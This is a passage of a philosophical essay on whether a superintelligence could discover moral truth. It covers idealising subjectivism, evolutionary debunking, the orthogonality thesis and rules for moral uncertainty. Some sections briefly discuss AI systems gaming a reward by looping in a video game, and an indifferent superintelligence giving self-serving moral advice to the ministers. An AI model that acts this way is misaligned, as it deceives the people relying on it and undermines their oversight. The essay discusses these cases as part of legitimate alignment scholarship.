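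Carlsmith's last worry is that the view makes people too passive. Suppose you should do whatever you would do if you had all the information, and you now have it. Then the answer to "What should I do?" is "whatever you would do", which is what you were trying to work out. At some point you have to choose, not predict your choice. He concedes that this isn't a problem for every version of the view, because desires can arise without anyone deciding to have them. But he concludes that people should treat their imagined ideal selves as advisers, so someone who discovered that their ideal self was a murderous villain could refuse to follow it.

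### One ideal viewpoint or many

David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a related problem in the 1990s, when many philosophers defined a person's own good as whatever that person would want with full information. The ideal self would presumably need to know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them fairly. Sobel points out in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that having experienced some lives can prevent a person from knowing others this way. Part of what it is like to grow up in a traditional Amish community is not knowing most of the alternatives, so somebody who has already experienced all the others can't experience that life as the Amish do.

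Even if the ideal self could live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, it would still have to judge those memories from some point of view. Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what people can appreciate depends on their character, and that no single character is suited to appreciating every life. A soldier and a monk, for example, may each need traits that keep them from seeing the point of the other's life.

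Sobel and Rosati were writing about what is good for one person, but the same difficulty affects moral questions. Imagine a minister, Ines, who cares about children's health, education and protecting towns from floods. Three versions of her have reflected equally well and rank three projects differently:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines as a former nurse | Vaccines | Schools | Flood defences |
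| Ines as a former teacher | Schools | Flood defences | Vaccines |
| Ines as a former engineer | Flood defences | Vaccines | Schools |

If they vote on two options at a time, vaccines beat schools by two votes to one, schools beat flood defences by two to one, and flood defences beat vaccines by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. A different voting rule might produce a winner, but the three would first have to agree on it. They could still agree to reject some options, such as spending the money on fireworks.

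### How the order of two arguments can matter

Carlsmith suspects that the order in which people learn things could also change which views they end up holding. Suppose Ines is 50% confident that we should maximise total welfare and 50% confident that we should maximise average welfare. She is going to hear two objections, that the total view implies the repugnant conclusion and that the average view can favour adding a miserable person over adding people with lives worth living.

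An objection to a theory divides its odds by four if she is undecided. But once she favours the theory, she has come to see its appeal, and an objection divides its odds by only two.

If she hears the objection to the total view first, the odds of the total view to the average view fall from 1:1 to 1:4. The objection to the average view then raises them only to 1:2. If she hears the objections in the other order, the odds rise to 4:1 and then fall to 2:1.

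| What Ines hears first | Confidence in the total view after one objection | After both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objection to the total view | 20% | 33% |
| Objection to the average view | 80% | 67% |

The vaccination programme raises the total but lowers the average. So if Ines acts on the theory she finds more convincing, she will refuse the programme in the first case and fund it in the second. In both cases she has heard the same two objections and forgotten nothing.

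If there is no moral truth apart from what people would accept on reflection, Ines has no record of correct answers to check her habit against. Someone might still call the habit a mistake, because she would end up back at 50% whichever objection came first if both always divided the odds by four. In many subjects we could show that a habit like hers is a mistake. For example, a weather forecaster who discounted evidence against her first guess would make worse forecasts.

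She might disapprove of the habit herself, in which case her ideal self would presumably drop it. Someone else might defend it on the grounds that people come to understand a theory by living with it, and that its awkward results then seem less awkward. Carlsmith asks what could count as a bias about values if there is no independent truth about them. A subjectivist can answer that a bias is whatever the person would want to correct, but then the answer depends on the person again.

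### Coherent people with terrible values

The different reflectors so far have all been fairly decent people. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the view for much stranger people, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. One, from Derek Parfit, cares about his future like anyone else, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Another, from Allan Gibbard, is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer. Both know all the facts and reason perfectly from their own values.

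Parfit thought it obvious that the first man has a reason to avoid the agony, whatever he cares about. Street disagrees. She thinks people imagine the eccentrics as ordinary humans with one odd preference, who would almost certainly be confused or self-deceived if they talked like this. When she describes in detail what a coherent eccentric would have to be like, he seems more like an alien than someone who has made an error. If she is right, nothing in Caligula's values gives him a reason to stop, and more intelligence would only make him better at causing pain.

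Yudkowsky can still say that Caligula acts wrongly, because when Yudkowsky uses the word "wrong", it refers to the human question. Carlsmith thinks this choice of words doesn't change the basic picture. Caligula could say with equal truth that showing mercy is "wrong-for-Caligula". Others could still condemn him and try to stop him, but they couldn't say that he had overlooked something.

Many people will see this as a good reason to reject the view. It seems plain that Caligula is mistaken about something, and that two people who disagree about torture disagree about more than words. Subjectivists can reply that this feeling is strong because real people have so much in common that a real torturer usually is ignoring something he would care about on reflection. That may well explain most cases, but Gibbard designed Caligula's case to rule out that explanation.

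### Which concepts to live by

Realism may not solve this problem completely. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund imagines that there are moral facts and that people know them all. He also imagines another community with a word, "right*", that guides its members' choices just as "right" guides ours but applies to different acts. They feel guilty when they fail to do what is right* and criticise others who fail to. Suppose that funding the vaccines is right but isn't right*, because "right" applies to the option with the larger total and "right*" to the one with the higher average.

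Someone who understands both "right" and "right*" might wonder which to live by. We can truly say that they ought to do what is right, but that answer uses our concept, and the other community can say just as truly that people ought* to do what is right*. Neither community has made a mistake about the facts, and there is no neutral word for asking whose concept is better. Eklund finds it hard even to state the question that seems to remain.

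Eklund explores the possibility that a word's role might determine what it refers to. Any word that guides choices as "right" does would then refer to the same property, so the two communities would be disagreeing, as realists want. But someone would have to explain how guiding choices can single out one property when the two communities choose differently.

Justin Clarke-Doane reaches a similar problem through mathematics in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020). For centuries mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's claim that through a point outside a line there is exactly one parallel line. They eventually found that it is true in flat geometry and false in others. Once somebody knows this, no question remains in pure mathematics about which geometry is correct. But if Ines learns that funding the vaccines is right in one sense and wrong in another, she still has to decide whether to fund them.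 Clarke-Doane concludes that no collection of facts, even moral facts, can settle what to do.

If he is right, a superintelligence that knew every moral truth would face the same choice as Ines. It might choose instantly because its designers had built it to use one concept, but it wouldn't have discovered that it should use that concept. A realist can object that someone who truly understands that an act is wrong already has their answer, and that asking "but shall I do it anyway?" shows weakness of will. That objection is more convincing when only one concept is available than when two serve the same purpose.

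### Whether this makes answers easier to find

These views don't imply that anything goes. Fred can be wrong about the box, Ines can be wrong about what she would think after hearing both objections, and a pill that makes someone want to kill doesn't make killing right. The starting point is arbitrary only in the sense that no argument could justify it to a mind with different values. Yudkowsky doubts that a source outside humanity would help. If a great light in the sky announced that people should kill babies, each person would still have to decide whether to obey, and should refuse. A realist can answer that the light would be mistaken, since it isn't true that people should kill babies. But this answer relies on the same human judgement that Yudkowsky is defending.

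Moral questions might even become easier to answer. What Ines would think after a year of reflection is a fact about her, which a superintelligence could study without any special access to moral truth. Suppose it predicted the results of 1,000 reasonable ways for her to reflect, and she condemned torture in all of them, favoured the vaccines in 520 and opposed them in 480. She would have a clear answer about torture, and she would know that further reflection probably wouldn't settle the question about vaccines. Carlsmith thinks a tolerant subjectivist can accept results like these. His own possible selves may disagree about many things, but he doesn't expect any plausible one to want to torture cats.

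The predictions would be hard to check, however, because Ines can hear the two objections for the first time in only one order. A researcher could give 1,000 ministers the objections in random order and compare the groups. That would show how much order matters on average, but not what Ines would have thought if she had heard them in the other order. Nobody could run the experiment on the galaxy-sized version of her. And if her reflection depends on chance, Hájek's point about untossed coins applies, and there may be no fact about what she *would* value, only probabilities.

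Values may also change before a decision's long-term consequences arrive. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* starts from the people alive when the machine begins its work. If people in a thousand years reflect just as carefully but care about different things, the programme might be wrong by their standards even if it was right by the standards of the people it started from. Yudkowsky wanted to leave room for humanity to grow and make new decisions, and he thought some of the key decisions properly belong to the people alive now. Giving future people's judgement equal weight would mean extrapolating from people who don't exist yet, and which people will exist depends partly on the decision.

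A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that idealising subjectivism might be only a temporary theory. Nobody now thinks a mathematical claim is true *because* an ideal version of themselves would believe it, but saying so might have been useful before people understood mathematics better. Carlsmith replied that he had once thought something similar. He had reasoned that if moral truths exist and careful reflection leads to them, people should reflect. If they exist but reflection doesn't reliably lead to them, it is still the best method anyone has. If reflection creates the answers, it is certain to reach them. He has since become less sure of this argument because it assumes that "reflect carefully" describes one definite process.

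## The view that a better reasoner would find the moral truth

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit wrote that belief in God had held back moral reasoning for most of history, and that many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. Nobody could yet predict whether they would come to agree, as mathematicians do, so he thought it was "not irrational to have high hopes". On this view, the contradictions in population ethics may just be problems that philosophers haven't solved yet because the subject is young.

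Parfit's account of the history is open to doubt. Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, points out that Catholic philosophers took much of their ethics from Aristotle because they believed anyone could work out what is good by reasoning. Religion therefore needn't have held back moral reasoning. People without a religion also disagree about justice, equality and when killing is wrong. But even if Parfit was wrong about religion, a few decades of disagreement among a fairly small number of specialists is poor evidence either way about whether moral questions have answers, because a new subject may mature as chemistry did or turn out to have nothing to discover.

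In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if moral questions have correct answers that people can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence could answer them more accurately than people can. The argument can also work for someone who thinks moral answers depend on us. Officials who don't know how to value a policy's results, for example, could ask the machine to estimate how they would value those results if they had better memories and had thought for a very long time.

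This view depends mostly on whether people lack moral knowledge because they reason poorly. A superintelligence reasons better than people by definition, but people may lack moral knowledge for some other reason.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a more detailed case in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), estimating a chance of about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, without predicting when. The blogger adds that AIs that missed the right answers would probably still get closer than people do.

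But getting closer to the moral truth may not be enough. In a companion essay, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the same blogger argues that one wrong answer about population could waste nearly all the value the future might have. Suppose an AI creates a trillion people, each with a welfare score of 5. On the total view, this is a gain of 5 trillion. But if the correct theory subtracts a critical level of 20 from each person's score, creating them is a loss of 15 trillion. An AI that was right about everything else could still do enormous harm by choosing the wrong theory.

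### Knowledge that nobody can check

One of the three reasons Bentham's Bulldog gives for optimism is that philosophers rarely need experiments, so AIs could make progress as fast as they can think. This is a reason to expect answers quickly, but it doesn't show that they would be correct.

Another reason is that people already know things that nobody can verify. For example, they know that stars still exist after moving beyond the visible universe, and that the universe didn't appear five minutes ago with false signs of great age. Evolution gave our ancestors a general ability to reason, and this knowledge came later, even though evolution didn't select them for getting such questions right. Bentham's Bulldog expects that AIs deliberately built to think clearly about philosophy would know more.

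The star example is less helpful than it looks, because people's confidence about distant stars comes from physics they have tested on nearer ones. Bentham's Bulldog also gives examples from philosophy, such as knowing that logical positivism is false and that maximising average welfare is not the right moral view. Logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or someone could check it by observation. Their own principle seems to fail this test, and a machine that was good at logic would detect the problem.

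The average view doesn't defeat itself in this way. Someone can accept that it can favour adding a miserable person without making a logical mistake. So if people know that the average view is false, they must know it through their intuitions about such cases, and better logic alone wouldn't give a machine those intuitions.

One explanation for this knowledge is that moral facts are facts about what people would value on reflection. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this can't explain how people know whether God exists or what time is like, because those facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes. He adds that if moral facts did depend on attitudes, AIs would find them easier to discover. That seems right if there is one definite way to reflect, but Carlsmith doubts there is.

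A machine might also lack some experience that moral knowledge requires. If it had never felt pain, it might not understand what is bad about pain. Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to learn human judgements from their training text, and suggests building conscious AIs if that isn't enough. But a machine that only repeats human judgements about pain can't check whether they are correct.

The last reason for optimism is that a world with superintelligence could devote a huge amount of thinking to inventing better ways to do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that inventing a reliable method might already require the ability to recognise right answers. AIs could propose many methods, but someone would still have to choose between them.

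### How many disputes turn on facts

A superintelligence would need less moral insight if most moral disputes were really about facts. Michael Dickens, who writes about how to do the most good, argued in July 2026 that discovering facts could eventually remove almost all moral disagreement. Here are some of his examples:

- Some people think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Dickens suspects they think this because the worst human suffering is far more intense than the greatest happiness. If so, a way to compare experiences directly would settle the dispute.
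- Some people think that making an existing person's life better matters in a way that creating a happy person does not. If there is no deep fact about what makes someone the same person over time, Dickens thinks this distinction collapses.
- Two identical copies of a mind might have twice as much experience as one, or only the same amount. Dickens thinks this is a factual question, although he has no idea how anyone would answer it.
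- People may reject the repugnant conclusion because they can't grasp large numbers, as Huemer also argues.

Facts like these could change many people's minds. But they wouldn't settle the choice between the total and the average, because people can accept every welfare score and still disagree about that choice. Similarly, if psychologists proved that people reject huge populations because they are bad with numbers, this would remove one objection to the total view without showing that the view is true. Someone might still reject it for a different reason, such as that people who never exist lose nothing.

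Dickens accepts that facts can't settle everything. He holds four basic beliefs that he doesn't think any investigation could confirm or refute:

1. Pleasure is good and suffering is bad.
2. Nothing else is good or bad in itself.
3. Other people's experiences matter, not just one's own.
4. Equally intense experiences matter equally, whoever has them.

Nearly everyone accepts the claims about pleasure and about other people. But many people think justice or a beautiful landscape matters apart from anyone's experience, or that a human's pain matters more than a pig's. Dickens sees no way to resolve those disputes, and the answers matter a great deal. If a pig's pain counts as much as a person's, for instance, many governments have badly mistaken priorities.

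Arguments do sometimes change such beliefs. The philosopher Peter Singer persuaded many people, including Dickens, to give animals' interests equal weight. Dickens says nobody has a good theory of what makes an argument for a basic moral claim good rather than just persuasive. A superintelligence might develop such a theory, and it would need one to know whether its own arguments were good.

### Judging work above one's own level

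Bentham's Bulldog proposes what the essay calls an escalating ladder. Human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether they reach conclusions the philosophers like. Developers would use the grades to improve the AIs until they reasoned somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after, and so on.

The ladder depends on each judge recognising philosophy that is better than the judge could produce. This often seems possible. Many people can tell that Parfit was an outstanding philosopher even though they could never have written his books.

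But Parfit's admirers disagree about whether he was right. They recognise his skill in drawing careful distinctions and thinking of objections others had missed. In mathematics, recognising good work is closely connected to recognising a true conclusion, because a reader can check each step of a proof. Readers can check the logic of a moral argument too, but they usually disagree about its premises. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best possible Kantian, who builds ethics on duty and respect for persons, might be neither better nor worse than the best possible utilitarian. The ladder could then produce brilliant defenders of both views without showing which is correct.

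Mistakes could also build up. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of rewarding a persuasive fallacy over a sound argument, and no later generation can undo the mistake. The chance that this never happens in 20 generations is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Several independent judges would improve the odds, and a later generation might well spot an earlier mistake, but extra judges wouldn't help much if they all inherited the same blind spot.

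Grading only the reasoning is harder than it sounds. Bentham's Bulldog allows that a sufficiently absurd conclusion, such as that the earth is flat, is evidence of bad reasoning somewhere. That is sensible, but graders who owned slaves might have treated the conclusion that slavery is wrong as absurd. If the graders ignore conclusions completely, they may reward clever nonsense, and if they don't, they may train the AIs to share their prejudices. (Bentham's Bulldog would also look for agreement among separately trained AIs, which helps only if their mistakes are different.)

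### From checkable questions to moral ones

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a plan by Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, is arguably the most promising. People would build several superintelligences that follow different rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simple theories. They might also differ in how they apply lessons from observation to questions that observation can't settle. People would test them all on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where the answers can be checked, and then put moral questions to the ones that did best.

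This plan should catch a lot of bad thinking. A machine that is overconfident about elections will probably be overconfident about ethics, and a machine that ignores the difference between a thousand and a million will make mistakes in both. The trouble is that two machines can be equally good at every checkable question and still disagree about right and wrong. Suppose three machines advise the government about the vaccination programme, which raises total welfare but lowers the average:

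| Machine | Score on checkable questions | Moral starting point | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | Maximise the total | Fund |
| B | 95% | Maximise the average | Refuse |
| C | 70% | Maximise the total | Fund |

The test gives the government a good reason to ignore C, but no reason to prefer A to B. Adding moral questions with obvious answers wouldn't help much, since A and B would both condemn torturing people for fun. To separate A from B, the testers would need a case where the total and average views give different answers. They would then have to decide for themselves which answer to mark as correct.

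Some rules for forming beliefs may also work better in science than in ethics. Physicists have good reason to prefer simple theories, because such theories have often predicted new observations correctly. The theory that we should maximise total welfare is simpler than many of its rivals, but there is no record of simple moral theories turning out to be true.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan might fail because the right moral answers depend on the right starting intuitions, but replies that training might give a superintelligence more accurate intuitions too, since it wouldn't have familiar human biases such as neglecting large numbers. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that if this plan didn't work, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that AIs had found the right answers. That may be true, but it is no reason to trust the plan. People could at least examine a machine's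 rules directly to judge whether they make sense for ethics, instead of relying only on its scores in other subjects.

### Consistent but wrong

Careful reasoning might only make a person's beliefs consistent. Suppose an official is 99% confident that foreigners feel pain, 90% confident that foreigners' pain doesn't matter, and 70% confident that pain is bad whoever feels it. These beliefs can't all be true. If he gives up the one he is least sure of, he will decide that pain is bad only when his compatriots feel it. A colleague with the last two confidence levels reversed will use the same method and conclude that foreigners' pain does matter.

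Besides telling the first official that his beliefs conflict, a superintelligence could point out that he would have dismissed the pain of people in his own country if he had been born abroad, and ask why a border should matter. Many people would find this convincing. But the argument relies on another moral belief, that where people were born isn't enough to justify treating them differently. If the official rejects that too, he may be wrong without being inconsistent.

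Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, expects more from consistency. He first points out that even a goal like making paperclips is too complicated to program in full. Someone would have to decide whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper left to hold. So a superintelligence would have to learn its goal. This seems impossible, because the machine would need a standard for judging the goal, and that standard would then be its real goal.

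Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard. The machine would adjust its goals and beliefs until they fitted together. People do something similar when they start with a vague wish for a good life and gradually work out what it involves by seeing what fits with their other aims and what they know.

He then argues that this would lead the machine to consider everyone. Because a program can copy itself and rewrite its memory, there would be no sharp line between its future self and a different program carrying on the same project. It would also see its human designers as earlier participants in that project, and there would be no sharp line between their goals and other people's. Petersen thinks that trying to make all these goals fit together is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

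This argument works best as an account of how a machine might understand people. To find out what its designers meant by "paperclip", it would have to learn why they wanted paperclips, but it wouldn't have to share their goals. People's goals also conflict, and there may be several coherent ways to combine them, including one that favours the total and one that favours the average.

Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He recognises that an argument with many plausible steps can have an improbable conclusion. For example, six independent steps that are each 82% likely have only about a 30% chance of all being true. He also admits that his argument may not apply to a machine with a goal so simple that its designers could specify it completely.

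### The Darwinian dilemma

If reasoning has to begin from moral beliefs, it matters where those beliefs come from. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues that natural selection has enormously influenced them. Most people think they have reason to stay alive, to return favours and to care for their own children more than for strangers, and ancestors with these attitudes tended to leave more descendants. Moral realists believe that there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. Street asks them how natural selection is related to those truths, and she argues that both possible answers create problems for their view.

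If there is no relation, evolution has pushed people's values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might reach Bermuda, but it would be a remarkable coincidence.

Street thinks science has a better explanation for our moral beliefs than the idea that our ancestors survived *because* they could recognise moral truths. Parents who believed they should look after their children did look after them, so more of the children lived. This explains why the belief spread whether or not it is true.

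In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin suggested that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Their philosophers could reason for centuries, but they would be starting from that belief. Street argues that reflection can't remove evolution's influence, because people test some of their values against others that evolution has also shaped. A superintelligence that started from human values would have the same difficulty, however well it reasoned.

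Street thinks people should give up realism rather than conclude that they have no moral knowledge. In her view, moral truth depends on what people value, so it is no surprise that their values are a guide to it.

In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), the realist David Enoch offers a different explanation of why people's values might match the moral truth. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution favoured creatures that valued survival, so if he is right, it pushed them towards valuing something good. The match would then not be a coincidence, even if nobody ever perceived a moral truth.

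Critics of this reply, including Street, say that it assumes what it needs to prove, because the belief that survival is good is one of the beliefs in question. A bee philosopher could assume that killing brothers is good, notice that evolution had led bees to approve of it, and conclude that bees have excellent moral judgement. Realists can answer that nobody can defend a basic source of knowledge without relying on it. People use their eyes to check whether their eyes work, for instance. This is fair, but scientists can also explain why seeing a cliff accurately helps an animal survive, and their explanation depends on there being a cliff. Nobody seems to need moral truths to explain why loving one's children helps the children survive. Enoch concedes that his account still involves some luck, since evolution might have favoured something that wasn't good.

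Other realists, including Parfit, rely more on reason. General intelligence evolved because it was useful, and people now use it to prove theorems that never helped anyone survive. Perhaps they can recognise moral truths in the same way. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that natural selection is unlikely to favour the belief that a stranger's welfare matters as much as one's own, because acting on it would usually mean having fewer descendants. They think this belief probably comes from reason, while the belief that one should favour one's own family is easier to dismiss as a product of evolution.

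If they are right, a superintelligence could usefully trace where each moral intuition came from and give less weight to those with suspicious origins. This might discredit the official's belief that foreigners don't matter. It would help the ministers less, because the total and average views both treat strangers and relatives equally. Another explanation of impartiality is that people evolved to sympathise with those around them and then extended this sympathy for the sake of consistency, in which case reason contributed only the consistency.

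The dilemma would also apply to an AI, even though it would have no evolutionary history of its own. If it learned its values from human writing, it would inherit evolution's influence on ours. If its developers gave it other values, they would have to explain why those values were likely to be true.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

A superintelligence might discover every moral truth and still ignore them all, like Yudkowsky's paperclip machine. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) compares moral truths to mathematical ones, which a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial could all discover. But Sekatskaya points out that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it, since people can break moral laws but not physical ones.

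Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), defends a stronger separation, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Dung argues that the paperclip machine wouldn't start caring about morality because caring would usually lead to fewer paperclips. As Dung puts it elsewhere, someone who wants their football team to win has a reason not to become a fan of the opposing team.

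The same reasoning can work in favour of morality. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with one clear, friendly goal wouldn't deliberately abandon it, just as a true friend wouldn't choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. So its initial goal matters a great deal.

Some scholars think intelligence and moral behaviour are hard to separate. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, observes that very few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis, although Werner Heisenberg may be an exception. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that moral and general learning depend on each other, citing research showing that psychopaths often have trouble with other kinds of learning too. If so, it might be hard to build a superintelligence that ignores morality.

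Dung replies that evidence of moral *understanding* doesn't show that understanding produces good motives. This is logically correct, but Railton's suggestion is about how minds develop in practice, which only evidence can settle. Dung offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, a method AI developers often use to train systems to score as high as possible on a measure the developers choose. Some systems have become very good at collecting points in a video game by going round in circles instead of playing as intended. Dung admits that nobody knows whether training on any measure at all could produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence.

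Another argument against the orthogonality thesis relies on moral internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, it seems to follow that it would want to do what is right. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

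Dung argues that this misunderstands internalism, which is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give good advice and feel no urge to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she means what other people mean when she says "I ought to". Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalists would conclude only that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement.

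On the strong internalist view, an indifferent superintelligence would have no sincere beliefs about its own obligations, although it could still predict what a careful and sincere person would conclude. Philosophers who reject internalism can say that it knows what is right but doesn't care.

Dung's argument is most convincing for a machine that has a definite goal and is motivated only by what serves that goal. People may not work like this, since they sometimes seem to change even their deepest aims after reflection. Dung suggests that human final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise, but this makes it hard to explain people who starve themselves for a cause. His other suggestion, that people and AIs may differ, is easier to defend. Petersen's argument is harder to dismiss for a machine that is still working out its goals, because its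 present goals may not be definite enough to determine which changes it should resist.

An indifferent superintelligence could still be a useful adviser, but only if it had a reason to be honest. If the paperclip machine advised the ministers to fund the vaccines, it might be because it had solved population ethics, or because it had calculated that a larger population would build more paperclip factories.

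## The view that acting rightly does not need the final answer

The ministers have to vote on the vaccination programme long before anyone solves population ethics or learns how the next thousand years will go. Some philosophers think they can still vote rightly. On this view, whether an act is right depends on the evidence and arguments a person has when they act, so people can make sound moral judgements even if no one can ever find the final answer.

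Jackson's doctor example shows the appeal of this view. If Jill gambled on drug B instead of prescribing the safe drug and happened to cure her patient, she would still have acted terribly. People judge a drunk driver in much the same way, even if he gets home without hitting anyone.

The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson think moral ignorance doesn't work like ignorance of facts. They hold that someone who acts on a false moral belief can act wrongly, however carefully they arrived at it. Imagine a slave owner in 1800 who has weighed the arguments he knows and is 90% sure that slavery is permissible. It would be strange if that made it right for him to own slaves.

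One reply is that the slave owner should never have been 90% sure, because he could see how the people he enslaved suffered. Another is that even if we accept his 90%, he is taking what he himself considers a one in ten chance of doing something monstrous, and all he gets in return is cheap labour. Nobody would think it right to take a 10% chance of poisoning a village to save money on pipes. The second reply doesn't work for an owner who feels completely certain, and in that case Harman and Weatherson seem to have the stronger argument.

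### Weighing moral theories by their probability

The reply about the slave owner treats moral theories like possible states of the world. MacAskill and colleagues turn this into a method. Each option gets a score under each theory for how much reason there is to choose it, which they call its choice-worthiness. The person deciding multiplies each score by their confidence in the theory, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

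Suppose a minister is choosing between two school lunch menus. Menu X contains meat, and menu Y is vegetarian and slightly less popular. She is 60% confident in theory A, under which only human interests count, and 40% confident in theory B, under which animal suffering counts as much as human suffering.

| | Theory A (60%) | Theory B (40%) | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menu X | 10 | −50 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−50) = −14 |
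| Menu Y | 8 | 0 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8 |

If she followed the theory she finds more likely, she would serve meat. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, call this rule "My Favorite Theory" and argue against it. Its most obvious fault is that it ignores how serious each mistake would be. Serving a vegetarian menu would be a small mistake if A is true, while serving meat would be a very serious one if B is true.

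The rule's result also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she notices that A comes in two versions, one about children's pleasure and one about their health, and she gives each 30%. Theory B is now her favourite at 40%, so under the rule she should serve the vegetarian menu, although she is no more worried about animals than before. She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, which is still the meat at 60%, but the same approach would have led Jill to gamble with her patient's life.

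The expected score has its own serious problem, which is that it depends on the units of each theory's scores. Dividing all of B's scores by 100 gives menu X −0.5 and leaves menu Y at 0. Theory B still ranks the menus the same way, and the proportions between its scores are unchanged, so it is hard to call this a different theory. But the expected scores are now 5.8 for the meat menu and 4.8 for the vegetarian one, so the minister should serve meat. The answer changes once B's scores shrink to less than 6% of their original size. Adding the two theories' scores is like adding dollars to yen without an exchange rate, because neither theory includes a way to convert its units into the other's.

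In this case she might find one, because both theories count the children's enjoyment and she could set the units so that a child's pleasure is worth the same on each. This is harder with a theory of rights, which may not measure anything in amounts of pleasure. Some theories only rank options, so they have no scores to convert.

When theories have scores but no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues suggest variance voting, which stretches or shrinks each theory's scores until all are equally spread out. This gives the theories equal weight before their probabilities are applied. With only two menus, the method always favours the likelier theory, so the minister would serve meat. But if she adds a third menu of unpopular meat, which scores 0 on A and −50 on B, and equalises the spread across all three, the vegetarian menu beats the popular meat by 0.84 to 0.27. Adding a menu that nobody would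 choose has changed which of the other two wins. She could measure the spread over a much wider set of options, but then she would have to decide which set.

If she uses expected scores, a theory that she thinks is almost certainly false can also determine her choice. If she gives a 0.1% chance to a theory on which serving meat scores −1,000,000, that theory alone contributes −1,000 to the total and outweighs everything else. Philosophers call this fanaticism.

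### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a way to handle both the units and the fanatics. The minister imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, so A has 60 and B has 40. The delegates negotiate as though each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which gives the smaller party some bargaining power, but the parliament actually adopts the option with the most votes.

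Suppose the minister must also decide where to build a clinic. On theory A, a site near the school is better by 30. On theory B, a site further away is better by 5, because it spares a wood full of animals. Without a deal, A's delegates expect 60% of what they want on both questions, which is 0.6 × 2 + 0.6 × 30 = 19.2. B's delegates expect 40%, which is 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 5 = 22. If A's delegates give up the lunches in return for the clinic, they get 30 and B's delegates get 50, so both sides agree to vegetarian school lunches and a clinic near the school.

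The deal doesn't depend on an exchange rate between the theories' scores, since each side uses only its own theory to compare the two questions. If B's scores are divided by 100, its delegates still gain from the deal, going from 0.22 to 0.5. A theory with a 0.1% probability gets one delegate in a thousand, however large its scores are.

The parliament has its own arbitrary features, though. If lunches were the only item on the agenda, A's delegates would have nothing to gain from a trade and would vote for meat. There may also be several deals that both sides prefer to none, so the parliament needs a rule for choosing between them. And delegates for a theory that absolutely forbids killing animals might refuse to trade at all.

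### Doubts about the rule itself

The minister may also be unsure which of these rules to use. She might be 70% confident in expected scores and 30% in following her favourite theory. If she weighs the two by her confidence, she is using the expected-score rule to decide whether to use it. If she looks for a higher rule to choose between them, she may be unsure about that one too, and so on without end.

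Sometimes the choice of rule doesn't matter, because every rule gives the same answer. If she finds a vegetarian menu that the children prefer to the meat, both theories favour it and she can stop there. In other cases she has to rely on a rule that she hasn't justified. The same is true outside ethics. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 story, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until someone adds a premise saying that it follows, and then another saying that *this* follows. Anyone who reasons has to draw the conclusion at some point without adding another premise to justify the step.

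Someone could insist that one rule for uncertainty is correct whether or not the minister believes in it. But then acting rightly still requires a final answer, about rules for uncertainty instead of about animals. Weatherson presses this point. If the minister can be bound by a rule for uncertainty that she doubts, it is hard to see why she can't be bound by a moral theory that she doubts. I think the other side's best reply is practical: a person who doesn't try to weigh her doubts will take risks like the slave owner's, and under any of the rules that are sensitive to stakes, he should have stopped.

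### Plans that are good enough in most futures

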